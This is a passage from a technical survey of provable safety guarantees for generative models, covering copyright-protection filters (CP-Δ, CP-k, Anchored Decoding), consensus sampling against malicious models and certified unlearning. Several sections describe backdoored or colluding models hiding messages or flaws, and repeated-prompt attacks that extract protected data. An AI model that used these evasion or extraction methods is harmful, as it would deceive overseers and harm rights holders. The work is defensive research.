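Let E be the set of all texts substantially similar to the work C. The safe model could produce one only by coincidence, and the probability of that usually shrinks exponentially with the length of C. If that probability is 2^(−300), a k of 50 still limits it to 2^(−250). Harmful answers are rarely so improbable under the safe model. If it gives some harmful answer to a prompt once in a million samples, or with probability about 2^(−20), then a k of 20 or more makes the limit useless because it allows a probability of about 1.

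The definition also allows KL divergence, with an extra condition. Draw an output from P and take the base-2 logarithm of its density ratio. Suppose that this logarithm stays within a factor of 1 ± η of its average, except with probability δ. If the KL divergence is at most k bits, then

P(E|x) ≤ 2^((1+η)k) × Q_C(E|x) + δ

We can prove this by splitting E into two parts. The max-divergence argument applies to the outputs whose log ratio is at most (1+η)k, and the remaining outputs have a total probability of at most δ under P.

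The δ term does not shrink as E becomes rarer. The distribution described earlier is one nat from its base model in KL divergence and gives a harmful answer in 9.5 per cent of samples. Its log ratio averages 1 nat, but is about −0.1 in most samples and 11.5 in the harmful ones. Unless η exceeds 10, δ is at least 0.095, so the bound allows all of the harmful probability. A useful δ must be smaller than the maximum harm rate the developer wants to guarantee, and confirming such a δ requires knowing about the rare outputs that sampling tends to miss.

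### Combining models trained on two halves of the data

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much compute, so Vyas and colleagues split the training data in half and train one model on each half, Q₁ and Q₂. If a work appears in only one training item, one of these models was not trained on it and can act as its safe model. If a work may appear in up to m items, the data must be split into m + 1 parts.

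Their CP-Δ algorithm combines the two models by taking the smaller probability for each output and rescaling:

P(y|x) = min(Q₁(y|x), Q₂(y|x)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of the two models' probabilities, which equals 1 minus the total variation distance between Q₁ and Q₂. No output is more than 1/Z(x) times as likely under P as under either model, so k is at most log₂(1/Z(x)).

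Suppose each model outputs its own memorized text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. The minimum is zero for both memorized texts, so P outputs neither. Z is 1/2, so every other output doubles in probability and k is one bit. A version for KL divergence replaces the minimum with the geometric mean √(Q₁Q₂). Its k is at most 2 log₂(1/Z), where Z is now the sum of the geometric means.

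Computing Z for whole texts would require summing over every possible text. A developer can avoid this sum by applying the rule to one token at a time or by drawing whole texts and rejecting some.

### CP-k step by step

The CP-k algorithm takes the second approach. It accepts any model P, including one trained on all the data, and a list of safe models that contains one for every protected work. For each prompt it proceeds as follows:

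1. Draw an output y from P.
2. Compute log₂(P(y|x)/Q(y|x)) for every safe model Q on the list.
3. If all these values are at most k, return y. Otherwise discard y and start again.

Let ν(x) be the probability that a single draw passes. The outputs that pass keep their relative probabilities, and the algorithm in effect divides each by ν(x) so that the total is 1. If P_k is the resulting distribution, every output that passes satisfies

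P_k(y|x) = P(y|x)/ν(x) ≤ 2^k × Q(y|x)/ν(x)

The max-divergence of P_k from every safe model is therefore at most k + log₂(1/ν(x)) bits. With k = 3 and ν(x) = 1/2, the bound is 4 bits, or a factor of 16, so an event with probability one in a million under a safe model has probability at most 16 in a million under P_k.

The developer chooses k, but ν depends on the prompt. If only one draw in a thousand passes, the guarantee loosens from 4 bits to almost 13 bits, which is a factor of about 8,000. This happens on prompts where P puts most of its probability on outputs that are unlikely under the safe models, which is where protection is most needed.

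CP-k needs 1/ν draws on average and must score each one under P and every safe model. It also changes P's ordinary behaviour. The total variation distance between P_k and P is at most 1 − ν, the share of P's probability that the filter rejects. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median log ratio, so that half of the draws pass. This adds only one bit to the guarantee, but the filtered model may differ substantially from P. A higher percentile preserves more of P but requires a larger k.

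CP-k always accepts an output whose log ratio is just below k and never accepts one whose log ratio is just above it. Smooth CP-k instead accepts y with probability min(1, 2^k Q(y|x)/P(y|x)), using the smallest Q(y|x) on the list. At k = 3, an output with a log ratio of 10 bits is accepted with probability 1/128. The guarantee has the same formula, and ν is at least as high because smooth CP-k accepts everything that CP-k accepts.

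The acceptance rate depends on how much the models overlap. Let d be the total amount by which P's probabilities exceed the smallest probability that any safe model gives each output. Smooth CP-k accepts at least a fraction 1 − d of the draws for any k ≥ 0. CP-k accepts at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), provided that k is at least log₂(2/(1 − d)). For d = 1/2, smooth CP-k at k = 0 limits each output's probability to 2 times its probability under any safe model, while CP-k needs k = 2 and only guarantees a limit of 12 times. If the safe models have no output in common, no model can stay within a finite k of all of them.

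A developer could limit a fine-tuning update by running CP-k with the updated model as P and the base model as the only safe model. This would not require a classifier to recognize harm. However, long answers would be a problem because the log ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If fine-tuning raises the log probability of ordinary answers by an average of 0.1 bits per token, a typical 300-token answer has a log ratio of 30 bits. With k = 3, CP-k would reject nearly every long answer, harmful or not.

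### The image and language experiments

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, to which they added copies of two other images. The copies made up about 2 per cent of the data. A model trained on all the data reproduced both added images. They also trained two safe models on separate halves of the data, and each reproduced only the added image in its half.

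With k at 500 bits, the filter rejected 3.5 per cent of the full model's draws, and none of 2,000 images from the filtered model copied either planted picture. The log ratios fell into two clearly separate groups, and the higher group consisted of exactly those images that closely resembled one of the planted pictures.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than this result. Its limit of just over 500 bits allows probabilities to grow by a factor of about 10^150. Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would generate a particular CIFAR-10 image, pixel for pixel, with a probability of about 2^(−7680), so the probability of exact copying would remain below 2^(−7000). The estimate leaves out near-copies, which are far more numerous. For an event with a probability of one in a million under the safe model, a factor of 10^150 sets no limit. The guarantee is this weak partly because a diffusion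 model turns noise into a picture in many steps, and the researchers could compute probabilities only for the whole sequence of steps, not for the final picture.

They applied CP-Δ to language one token at a time, using pairs of small models trained on separate parts of C4, a large collection of web text. The loss in the table measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

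| Model size | Loss of the original models | Loss under CP-Δ | Average k per token | k as a share of token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3.87 | 3.78 | 0.508 bits | 13% |
| 350 million parameters | 3.20 | 3.16 | 0.228 bits | 7% |

CP-Δ slightly improved prediction, perhaps because combining two models averages out some of their errors. The KL version improved it more, with losses of 3.70 and 3.13.

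At 0.228 bits per token, a 100-token text accumulates about 23 bits, a factor of roughly seven million. The researchers roughly estimate that the safe model would write any specific passage of that length with a probability of around 2^(−320), so copying it would stay extremely unlikely. But the same factor would put no useful limit on a harmful event with a one-in-a-million probability under the safe model. The 0.228 bits are an average over random passages from the training data, and a prompt chosen to extract something could have a much larger k.

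### Consensus sampling

CP-k requires the developer to know which models are safe. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) drops this requirement. Its method uses n models and assumes only that s of them are safe, without knowing which. The others may be malicious. The method is meant for harms that cannot be reliably detected by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an image or a flaw planted in a long program.

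In each round, the algorithm picks one of the n models at random, draws an output y from it and computes the probability of y under all n models. It accepts y with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all n probabilities)

If the algorithm accepts no output in R rounds, it abstains. Suppose that n = 3 and s = 2, and that an output has probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0003 under the three models. The algorithm accepts it with probability 0.75. If the third model's probability is 0.03 instead, the acceptance probability falls to 0.015, because the output is at all likely under only one model.

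The proof that this limits risk is short. The algorithm draws y with a probability equal to the average over all n models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the probability of returning y in any one round is exactly the average of its s smallest probabilities. This is no larger than the average over any s of the models, including the s safest. Adding up over all harmful outputs, and over at most R rounds, gives

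probability of a harmful answer ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models

This holds for any definition of harm, because the max-divergence of the returned answers from the average of the safe models is at most log₂ R bits.

Let Z be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output. A round succeeds with probability Z, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. Bringing the abstention rate below 1 per cent could then take 44 rounds. The risk factor would still be at most 10, not 44, because Kalai and colleagues also show that it never exceeds 1/Z. They prove that any rule that abstains less often has a higher worst-case risk factor.

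CP-Δ is closely related to the case s = 1, which uses only the smallest probability. This protects against any number of bad models as long as one is safe, but it also lets a single malicious model stop the system from answering by assigning almost no probability to any sensible output.

In an experiment with the image model Janus-Pro-7B, Kalai and colleagues used two ordinary copies of the model and a third source that hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each image. Picking one of the three at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling returned no tampered images, although with so few prompts the true rate could be as high as 12 per cent. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round, 23 per cent with two, 10 per cent with three and none with four. The two safe sources had identical distributions and the third gave no probability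 to ordinary images, so Z was about one half. The abstention rates therefore roughly fit the formula, which gives 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent.

Separately trained models would overlap far less. Small differences between two language models, such as in their punctuation habits, can add up over a long answer, and Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap may be exponentially small in the answer's length. The overlap is much larger for short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula. Kalai and colleagues also expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training, because an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than n − s of the models, while some jailbreaks already work on many models at once.

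### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a variant, reliable consensus sampling, that always answers. If all R rounds fail, it returns to the rejected candidates and keeps those with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. Among these, it returns the one with the largest sum of its n − s highest probabilities. The risk bound becomes

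R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that this forced choice is harmful. The paper treats the second term as negligible for large R. That is correct if Z is well above zero, but with Z at one in a million and R at 100, the forced choice happens 99.99 per cent of the time and the bound is practically ρ. The theorem sets no limit on ρ. The selection rule can even favour an attacker. When R is no larger than s, every rejected candidate stays in contention, and a malicious model that gives its own answer a probability of 1 also gives it a very high score.

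The paper reports that its method had a "safe rate", the share of all runs in which a safe model wrote the returned answer, of 83 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for consensus sampling. Consensus sampling abstained in 72 per cent of runs, which lowered its safe rate even though abstentions harm nobody. When it answered, a safe model had written the answer about 72 per cent of the time. In a further test where the unsafe models colluded, consensus sampling abstained in 83 per cent of runs and had a safe rate of 1.5 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the new method. The unsafe models in these experiments were simulated, and the safe rate measures which model wrote an answer rather than whether the answer was harmful.

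### A protected model that recites its training data

Aloni Cohen (2026) proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that near access-freeness does not always prevent copying. The proof uses a deliberately bad training method, which trains an ordinary language model and adds a lookup table linking a short description of each work's ideas to its full text. The model outputs the full work when a prompt matches its description and otherwise answers normally.

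Suppose CP-Δ is applied to training data whose first half contains a picture book, and a user enters a one-line description of the book. Q₁ recites the book with probability 1 and gives every other text probability 0. Q₂ has no table entry for the book and answers normally, so it gives the book's exact text a tiny probability, say 2^(−300). The minimum of the two is 2^(−300) for the book and 0 for every other text, so after rescaling, the protected model recites the book with certainty.

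This is consistent with the theorem. Z is 2^(−300) for this prompt, so k is 300 bits and the event bound on the probability of copying is 2^300 × 2^(−300) = 1. The guarantee is therefore useless for the one prompt that matters, even though the prompt contains none of the book's protected wording.

The rescaling causes the failure, and a rule that can abstain avoids it. On the same prompt, consensus sampling with s = 1 would output the book with probability at most R × 2^(−300) and would almost certainly abstain instead. CP-k, applied to a model trained on all the data, would reject every draw and never finish. A developer can fix that by refusing after R rejected draws. For any answer other than the refusal, the bound is then at most k + log₂ R bits, however small ν is.

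A model trained in practice can behave like a lookup table once it starts reciting a memorized passage. If one half-model is certain of the next token, token-level CP-Δ must choose that token. This may help explain a result in *Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024), which compares CP-Δ with CP-Fuse, a method that keeps the text written so far about equally likely under both models. With models deliberately overfitted to their training data, both methods produced fluent text, but CP-Δ reproduced substantially more memorized material.

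### Repeated and adaptive prompts

A guarantee for each prompt also weakens when a user sends many prompts. Aloni Cohen constructs a model that satisfies near access-freeness for a fixed k, however small, and still reveals its whole training set. The safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin flip. The protected model answers prompt j with a coin that leans slightly toward the jth bit of the training data. At k = 0.1 bits, the coin shows the correct bit 53.6 per cent of the time. A user can recover each bit by repeating its prompt and taking the majority answer. By a standard bound on majority votes, about 5,400 repetitions per bit are enough to recover 10,000 bits, roughly a page of text, with 99 per cent confidence. When k is at least one bit, each answer can reveal k bits of the data, rounded down.

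The protection weakens over repeated prompts at a rate that depends on the kind of harm. If a single answer is enough to cause harm, the risk grows at most in proportion to the number of prompts. With k = 4 bits and a safe probability of at most one in a million for every prompt, the chance of any harmful answer in 1,000 prompts is at most 1.6 per cent, even if the user adapts each prompt to earlier answers. If the harm comes from combining several answers, the limit must cover the whole conversation, and the bits add up. Ten answers at 4 bits each allow the probability of a harmful conversation to grow by a factor of up to 2^40, about a trillion. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in consensus sampling, where each answer can leak up to log₂(R + 1) bits of a hidden message.

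Aloni Cohen also reviews an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi on image models protected by a version of CP-k. The attacker repeats a prompt and keeps the image most similar to a target work. Compared with generating a single image, repetition raised the success rate from 0.40 to 13.64 per cent when the prompt was the target's original caption, and from 8.52 to 77.36 per cent when the prompt was specially optimized. The attacked system fixed the share of outputs it accepted rather than k, so the CP-k theorem does not directly apply to it. Even so, the single-image success rates show that short prompts can make copying fairly likely under this kind of filter.

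Aloni Cohen proposes a definition that covers the entire interaction between user and model. It compares reality with a "clean room", in which the same user works with a model trained without a given work or anything derived from it. Training is (κ, β)-clean if every user who would copy with probability at most β in the clean room copies with probability at most κ in reality. These probabilities account for the randomness of training and all the user's choices, whereas near access-freeness concerns one answer from a finished model.

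Differentially private training satisfies this definition if each protected work affects at most one item in the training data. Privacy limits how much that item can change the distribution of trained models, and nothing a user does with the model afterwards can weaken the limit. For training with parameters ε and δ on data derived from N protected works, κ can be as low as

(e^ε N + 1)β + Nδ

The factor N makes this condition hard to meet. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, a 10 per cent limit on copying requires a β of about three in a billion. Aloni Cohen gives about one in a million for this case, but the formula exceeds 1 with that value. He expects the approach to be practical mainly for fine-tuning on tens of thousands of carefully checked items. He also grants that near access-freeness may still give useful protection in many ordinary settings.

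### A safe model for harmful knowledge

All these guarantees are relative to a safe model, so they cannot make a system safer than that model. If a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will comply, and near access-freeness lets the protected model do the same. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable for copyright, since the model adds nothing from its training data. The same logic would permit a model to translate or tidy up dangerous instructions that a user supplies, if the safe model would too.

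Removing one book from the training data is also much easier than removing a dangerous capability. Instructions for making a toxin may appear in hundreds of documents, in different words, and a capable model might work out missing steps from ordinary chemistry. Splitting the data in half would leave the knowledge in both halves, so both models would give the harmful answer a high probability. If 200 documents contained it, the method would need 201 parts to guarantee that one part lacked it, and each model would train on only half a per cent of the data.

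Vyas and colleagues mention two other ways to get a safe model that might suit harmful knowledge better. One is to train it on a small dataset that people have checked item by item, which could exclude dangerous subjects altogether. The other is to train it on data from before the protected material existed, which would help only with recent discoveries. Kalai and colleagues suggest using a small, less capable model as a common anchor, because it is unlikely to insert hidden messages or subtle flaws.

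A small, weak model may be safe only because it lacks the knowledge for difficult tasks, which makes it a poor reference for useful answers. Suppose a capable model gives the correct solution to a hard problem with probability 1/2 and the small model gives it with probability 2^(−40). The log ratio is 39 bits, so a filter with k = 3 rejects the solution, just as it would reject dangerous instructions with the same ratio. Kalai and colleagues propose narrowing the gap between the models by having large models write short hints for the small one or check its finished answers. Hints could bring the small model's probability for the correct solution close to the large model's. But the guarantee would then be relative to the small model with those hints in its prompt, and a hint can contain the dangerous knowledge.

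## Anchored Decoding and limits set token by token

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, without computing a distribution over whole answers. At each step it gives a probability to every possible next token, based on the prompt and the tokens written so far (the prefix), and one token is drawn. Under a limit on whole answers, the best choice of first token depends on a sum over every possible continuation, and with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens there are about 10^1021 possible answers of 200 tokens. Rejecting finished answers avoids this sum but can discard nearly every long answer. A developer can instead set a limit for each token and add these up to get a limit for the whole answer.

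### How divergences add up

Let P be the limited model and Q the reference model. The density ratio of an answer is the product of the density ratios of its tokens, so its log ratio is the sum of theirs. The KL divergence between the answer distributions is therefore exactly the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the prefixes that P generates. Because this average weights each prefix by its probability under P, even a large divergence after a rare prefix can add little to the total.

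Worst-case limits on max-divergence add across tokens. If no token at step t can become more than e^(ε_t) times as likely, whatever the prefix, then no answer of T tokens can become more than e^(ε₁ + … + ε_T) times as likely. An answer reaches this limit only if each of its tokens becomes more likely by the maximum factor.

Rényi divergence of order α also adds, provided that the limit at each step holds for every prefix. To see this, take the sum inside the logarithm for whole answers and group together the answers that differ only in their last token. Each group contributes the term for its prefix multiplied by

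Σ Q_T(y) (P_T(y)/Q_T(y))^α

where P_T and Q_T are the two models' distributions over the last token. This factor is at most e^((α−1)ε_T) for every prefix, so it can come out of the sum. Repeating the step for each earlier token gives a total divergence of at most ε₁ + … + ε_T.

Limiting the average divergence over prefixes would not be enough, because a large divergence after a rare prefix may barely affect the average, as with rare prompts. Suppose two models differ only after a first token with probability 0.001, where their order-2 divergence is 10 nats. The average divergence at the second step is 0.01 nats, but the divergence over both tokens is ln(0.999 + 0.001 × e^10), or about 3.1 nats.

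The increases allowed for each token multiply over the length of an answer. If each token can become at most 5 per cent more likely, a 500-token answer can become up to 1.05^500, or about 4 × 10^10, times as likely. An update reaches this factor for every 500-token answer the model can still write if, at each step, it drops tokens with a total probability of 4.8 per cent and scales up the rest by 5 per cent. Keeping the factor for the whole answer below ten would require a cap of 0.46 per cent per token.

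The risk of rare events grows much more slowly if the cap also covers losses, so that no token's probability can fall by more than a factor of 1.05. Gains and losses then largely cancel. A standard result from differential privacy limits the Rényi divergence at each step to α × (ln 1.05)²/2, which comes to about 0.6α nats over 500 tokens. At the best order, α ≈ 4.8, the event bound limits the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 0.017 per cent. The max-divergence can still reach 24.4 nats, which gives no limit for that event.

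### How Anchored Decoding spends its budget

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of this kind to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. The method combines a capable "risky" model R, whose training data may include such books, with a weaker safe model Q, trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. It draws each token from a mixture P that stays as close to R as a limit on its divergence from Q allows. The method needs the next-token probabilities of both models but no further training.

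The main version measures the budget in KL divergence. At each step it looks for the distribution closest to R whose KL divergence from Q is at most k_t nats. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

P_t(y) ∝ Q_t(y)^(1−w) × R_t(y)^w

The reason is similar to the one for reward fine-tuning. For any λ ≥ 0, the sum D_KL(P‖R) + λ D_KL(P‖Q) equals (1 + λ) times the KL divergence of P from the geometric mean with w = 1/(1 + λ), plus a constant. The sum is therefore smallest when P is that mean. The algorithm searches numerically for the weight w at which D_KL(P‖Q) equals the budget. If R is within the budget, w is 1 and the token comes from the risky model alone.

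A second version limits max-divergence by capping each token's probability:

P_t(y) = min(c × R_t(y), e^(k_t) × Q_t(y))

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Unlike in smooth CP-k, the scaling happens inside the minimum, so no token exceeds its cap.

With the same budget, the KL version can give a memorized word a much higher probability than the max-divergence version. Suppose the risky model gives the memorized next word of a novel a probability of 99 per cent, the safe model gives it 0.1 per cent, and both models give all other words the same relative probabilities. With a budget of 1.5 nats, the memorized word has a probability of 31 per cent under the KL version and 0.45 per cent under the max-divergence version.

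Most steps need less than their share of the budget because the two models often agree. He and colleagues therefore carry the unused part forward. The developer sets a basic allowance k, and the budget for the t-th token is

k_t = max(0, t × k − divergence spent so far − prefix debt)

The prefix debt reduces the budget for prompts that the risky model seems to have memorized. The algorithm computes the log ratio ln(R/Q) for each token of the prompt and averages the five largest, counting negative values as zero. If the debt is 5 nats and k is 1.5, the budget is zero for the first three tokens, so they come from the safe model alone. The budget for the fourth token is 1 nat.

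Carrying budget forward also allows short bursts of recitation. In the same example, suppose the mixture has used an average of 0.2 nats per token over the first 20 tokens. It then has 22.5 nats available for the next token. Drawing the memorized word above at its full 99 per cent probability uses 6.8 nats, so the mixture could draw three such words in a row from the risky model without restriction.

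The first t tokens of any text use at most t × k nats in total, however much the amount varies from token to token. He and colleagues prove this for both versions, and the argument for adding Rényi divergences extends it to finite orders, because the amount used at each step depends only on the prefix. The reference is the safe model under the same sampling settings, such as temperature, that the developer applies to the mixture, so any base rate used in the event bound must come from the safe model under those settings.

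### Copying and usefulness in the experiments

He and colleagues tested six pairs of models, matching each of three risky models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout) with each of two safe ones (Comma 7B and TinyComma 1.8B). They trained TinyComma themselves to share Llama 3.1's vocabulary, so the method can work on tokens for that pair. In the other five pairs, the two models have different vocabularies, so the method works on single bytes instead.

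They gave the models excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels and measured copying in six ways, including the longest run of copied words and the share of continuations that overlapped heavily with the original. They scored each setting by how much it closed the gap in copying between the risky and safe models, averaged over the six measures. To measure usefulness, they had a language model rate the fluency of the continuations from 1 to 5, and they used web searches to check what share of the claims in generated biographies were supported. The table gives results for TinyComma 1.8B with Llama 3.1 70B, using the KL version.

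| Allowance k per token | Total over 200 tokens | Copying gap closed | Longest copied run, in words | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | – | 100% | 1.7 | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| 0.1 nats | 20 nats | 100% | 1.6 | 0.10 | 3.14 |
| 1.5 nats | 300 nats | 99.6% | 1.7 | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 2 nats | 400 nats | 98% | 1.9 | 0.52 | 3.93 |
| 5 nats | 1,000 nats | 80% | 3.5 | 0.53 | 4.02 |
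| 10 nats | 2,000 nats | 55% | 5.8 | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| 15 nats | 3,000 nats | 10% | 9.9 | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| Risky model alone | – | 0% | 10.7 | 0.52 | 4.04 |

He and colleagues define high protection as closing at least 75 per cent of the gap. Their main result for this pair uses k = 5 and reaches a factuality of 0.53 and a fluency of 4.02. The best competing method at that level of protection was TokenSwap, which takes the probabilities of common function words from the small model and scored 0.44 and 3.77. CP-Fuse scored 0.20 and 3.21, but it is designed for two comparable models trained on separate data, so this was not a fair test of it. A developer who cares mainly about copying would do better with k = 2, which removes nearly all copying and only slightly reduces fluency and factuality.

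Copying returns sharply between k = 10 and k = 15. Given the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the mixture wrote a new continuation at k = 10 but reproduced the novel's next fifteen words at k = 15, just as the risky model did. The prefix debt probably explains part of this. He et al. found that copying usually starts within the first few tokens, and a debt of, say, 12 nats leaves no budget for the first token at k = 10 but 3 nats at k = 15. One or two tokens from the safe model may be enough to lead the text away from the novel.

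With a second model this small, generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama 3.1 70B alone. The byte-level version was 1.5 times slower and took 3.6 seconds to produce its first byte because computing the prefix debt byte by byte is slow.

The researchers also compared variants of the method on this pair. Removing the prefix debt or giving every token the same fixed budget made the trade-off between copying and usefulness worse. The max-divergence version had a better trade-off for fluency than the KL version but worse factuality. The strict cap may be the cause, because the safe model often gives a correct date or surname a very low probability, and the cap then suppresses it as strongly as it would a line copied from a novel.

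### What the budget guarantees against copying

The budgets are in nats because the cap multiplies probabilities by e^k. He and colleagues tried allowances from 0.1 to 20 nats per token over 200 tokens, for totals of 20 to 4,000 nats. At the byte level, the same allowances apply over 800 steps, so the totals are four times as large. The paper lists no separate budgets for the max-divergence version. If that version used the same range, even the smallest total, 20 nats, would allow an answer to become e^20 (about 5 × 10^8) times as likely as under the safe model.

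Such a factor can still rule out copying a long passage. Suppose the safe model gives each successive token of a passage from a novel a probability of one in 30, or 3.4 nats of surprisal. A 200-token passage then has 680 nats, which is a probability of about 10^(−295). With k = 1.5 nats per token, the max-divergence budget for the passage is 300 nats, which allows the probability to rise to at most 10^(−165).

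Vyas and colleagues reason the same way about their own token-level method. They call this interpretation crude because it assumes that the divergence stays near its average and that the passage is not much easier for the safe model to predict than other text. Anchored Decoding doesn't need the first assumption because it fixes the budget in advance. The second assumption can fail for famous lines, which bloggers and forum users may have quoted in openly licensed text.

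For the KL version, the theorem of He and colleagues limits only the total KL divergence, and a total of 300 nats would allow a model to recite the passage in up to 44 per cent of samples. But the algorithm also limits the sum of the per-token KL divergences along every individual text, which is a much stronger condition. The mixture can favour the passage most by using a KL divergence of 1.5 nats at each token, which raises each token's probability from one in 30 to 63 per cent. The probability of all 200 tokens is then at most 0.63^200, or about 10^(−40).

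At k = 5, neither version gives a guarantee for this passage, because reciting it uses only 3.4 nats per token. The 80 per cent reduction in copying at that setting is therefore measured but not proved, at least for passages about as predictable under the safe model as this one. At k = 1.5, both the experiments and the proof indicate that long verbatim copying should practically never happen. Aloni Cohen's objection that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still copy verbatim therefore applies when the budget is large, but hardly applies to long passages when it is small.

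These calculations concern one exact text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, points out that exact matching misses near-verbatim copies, which carry similar risks and are combinatorially numerous. Changing any 10 of the 200 tokens, with 100 alternatives for each, would give about 2 × 10^36 variants. If each were as improbable as the original, their combined probability under the max-divergence budget of 300 nats would still be at most about 10^(−129). The margin of safety is much smaller for short passages or loose paraphrases.

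### Why the same budget does not limit harmful answers

The total budget grows with the length of the output, as does the improbability of an exact passage, but the improbability of a harmful answer need not grow, because the event includes every wording that would do harm. If the safe model gives some harmful answer to a prompt once in a million samples, that event's improbability is 13.8 nats, whether the answers are 50 tokens long or 500. Every total budget in the experiments exceeds 13.8 nats. Even with a total budget of 20 nats, the event bound allows the mixture to give a harmful answer every time, under both KL divergence and max-divergence.

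Holding such an event to ten in a million would require a max-divergence budget of 2.3 nats for the whole answer, or 0.0115 nats per token for a 200-token answer. The experiments suggest that so small a budget would leave little reason to use the risky model. In the KL version, even a total budget of 20 nats left the mixture's factuality at 0.10, barely above the safe model's 0.09.

He and colleagues suggest that the method could also enforce safety policies or prevent unsafe code, but they didn't test it on harmful requests. Their results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, give reason to doubt that it would work. TinyComma solved 1.8 per cent of the problems and Llama 3.1 70B solved 50.6 per cent. The mixture solved 48.8 per cent at k = 1.5, the setting that removed almost all copying. A budget that preserves nearly all of the larger model's programming skill would probably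 preserve much of its dangerous knowledge too.

The limit is more useful if the safe model's refusal depends on the first few tokens. The first five tokens can use at most 5k nats, however long the answer becomes. Suppose a safe model begins to comply with a harmful request within its first five tokens in only one of every million samples. At k = 0.1, the max-divergence version can begin to comply in at most 1.6 samples per million, which also limits how often it can give harmful answers that start that way. At k = 1.5 the limit is 0.18 per cent, and at k = 5 there is no limit. The KL version is much weaker, allowing compliance in about 5 per cent of samples at k = 0.1. The calculation doesn't cover answers that open with a refusal and turn harmful later. It also requires a safe model that has learned to refuse, but TinyComma and Comma 7B are base models without that training.

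## Certified removal and what it promises about outputs

Rejection filters and anchored decoding need a safe model that runs beside the deployed one. Certified unlearning instead compares the deployed model with a hypothetical retrained model, which a developer would get by training from scratch without the data to be removed (the forget set). Retraining a large model costs too much, so an unlearning algorithm adjusts the existing weights. Unlearning is certified if a proof shows that the distribution of the adjusted weights is close to the distribution that retraining would produce.

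The proof concerns probabilities because training is random. The starting weights, the order of the examples and any added noise differ from run to run. Let U be the weights after unlearning and R the weights after retraining. They are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible weights,

P(U ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(R ∈ S) + δ

P(R ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(U ∈ S) + δ

With δ = 0, this means the max-divergence is at most ε in both directions, because applying each inequality to smaller and smaller sets around a single setting of the weights limits the density ratio there to e^ε. A positive δ allows exceptions, so at δ = 10⁻⁵, one unlearning run in 100,000 may produce weights that retraining could never produce.

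The value of ε also limits how well an observer can tell unlearned weights from retrained ones. If a coin flip decides which the observer receives and δ = 0, the observer can guess correctly at most a fraction e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 52.5 per cent at ε = 0.1, 73 per cent at ε = 1 and 99.3 per cent at ε = 5.

### From privacy to unlearning

In differential privacy, the two distributions come from training on datasets that differ in one person's record. Unlearning uses the same inequality to compare the model after deletion with a model retrained without the deleted records. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) posed the problem of deleting individual records from a trained model efficiently. As *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) restates its definition, the model after deletion must have exactly the same distribution as a retrained one, so ε and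 δ are both 0. Ginart and colleagues achieved this for k-means clustering, which groups data points around k centres. Their two algorithms made deletion over 100 times more efficient on average across six datasets, with clusters of similar quality to those of a standard method.

Exact deletion is hard for most other models. In 2020 Chuan Guo and colleagues allowed a positive ε and δ and called the result certified removal. In 2021 Neel and colleagues considered a stream of deletion requests and applied the inequality to whatever the developer publishes, which may be predictions or noisy weights. The same year, Sekhari and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the output of the same procedure when it starts from the retained data and has nothing to forget. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a broader definition that allows any reference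 algorithm that uses only the retained data. To use the event bound, a developer must therefore estimate the base rate of harm under the particular reference in the proof, which may be noisier than an ordinarily retrained model.

Differentially private training provides an unlearning certificate without any unlearning step, but the certificate is weak for large forget sets. If δ = 0 and ε is 0.1 for each document, the limit for 200 documents together is 20 nats.

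### Certified removal for a linear model

Guo and colleagues' mechanism applies to linear classifiers such as logistic regression, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. Training finds the weights w that minimize

L(w) = Σ ℓᵢ(w) + (λn/2) |w|²

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i, n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. At the minimum, w*, the gradient of L is zero.

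To remove the last example, the developer drops its loss and its share of the penalty. The remaining loss L′ has gradient −Δ at w*, where Δ = ∇ℓₙ(w*) + λw*. A Newton step treats L′ as a bowl with the same curvature everywhere and moves straight to the bottom of that bowl:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L′ at w*. For a squared-error loss, the quadratic approximation is exact, so w⁻ is the minimum that retraining would find. For logistic regression, the curvature changes slightly between w* and w⁻, so a small gradient g remains at w⁻.

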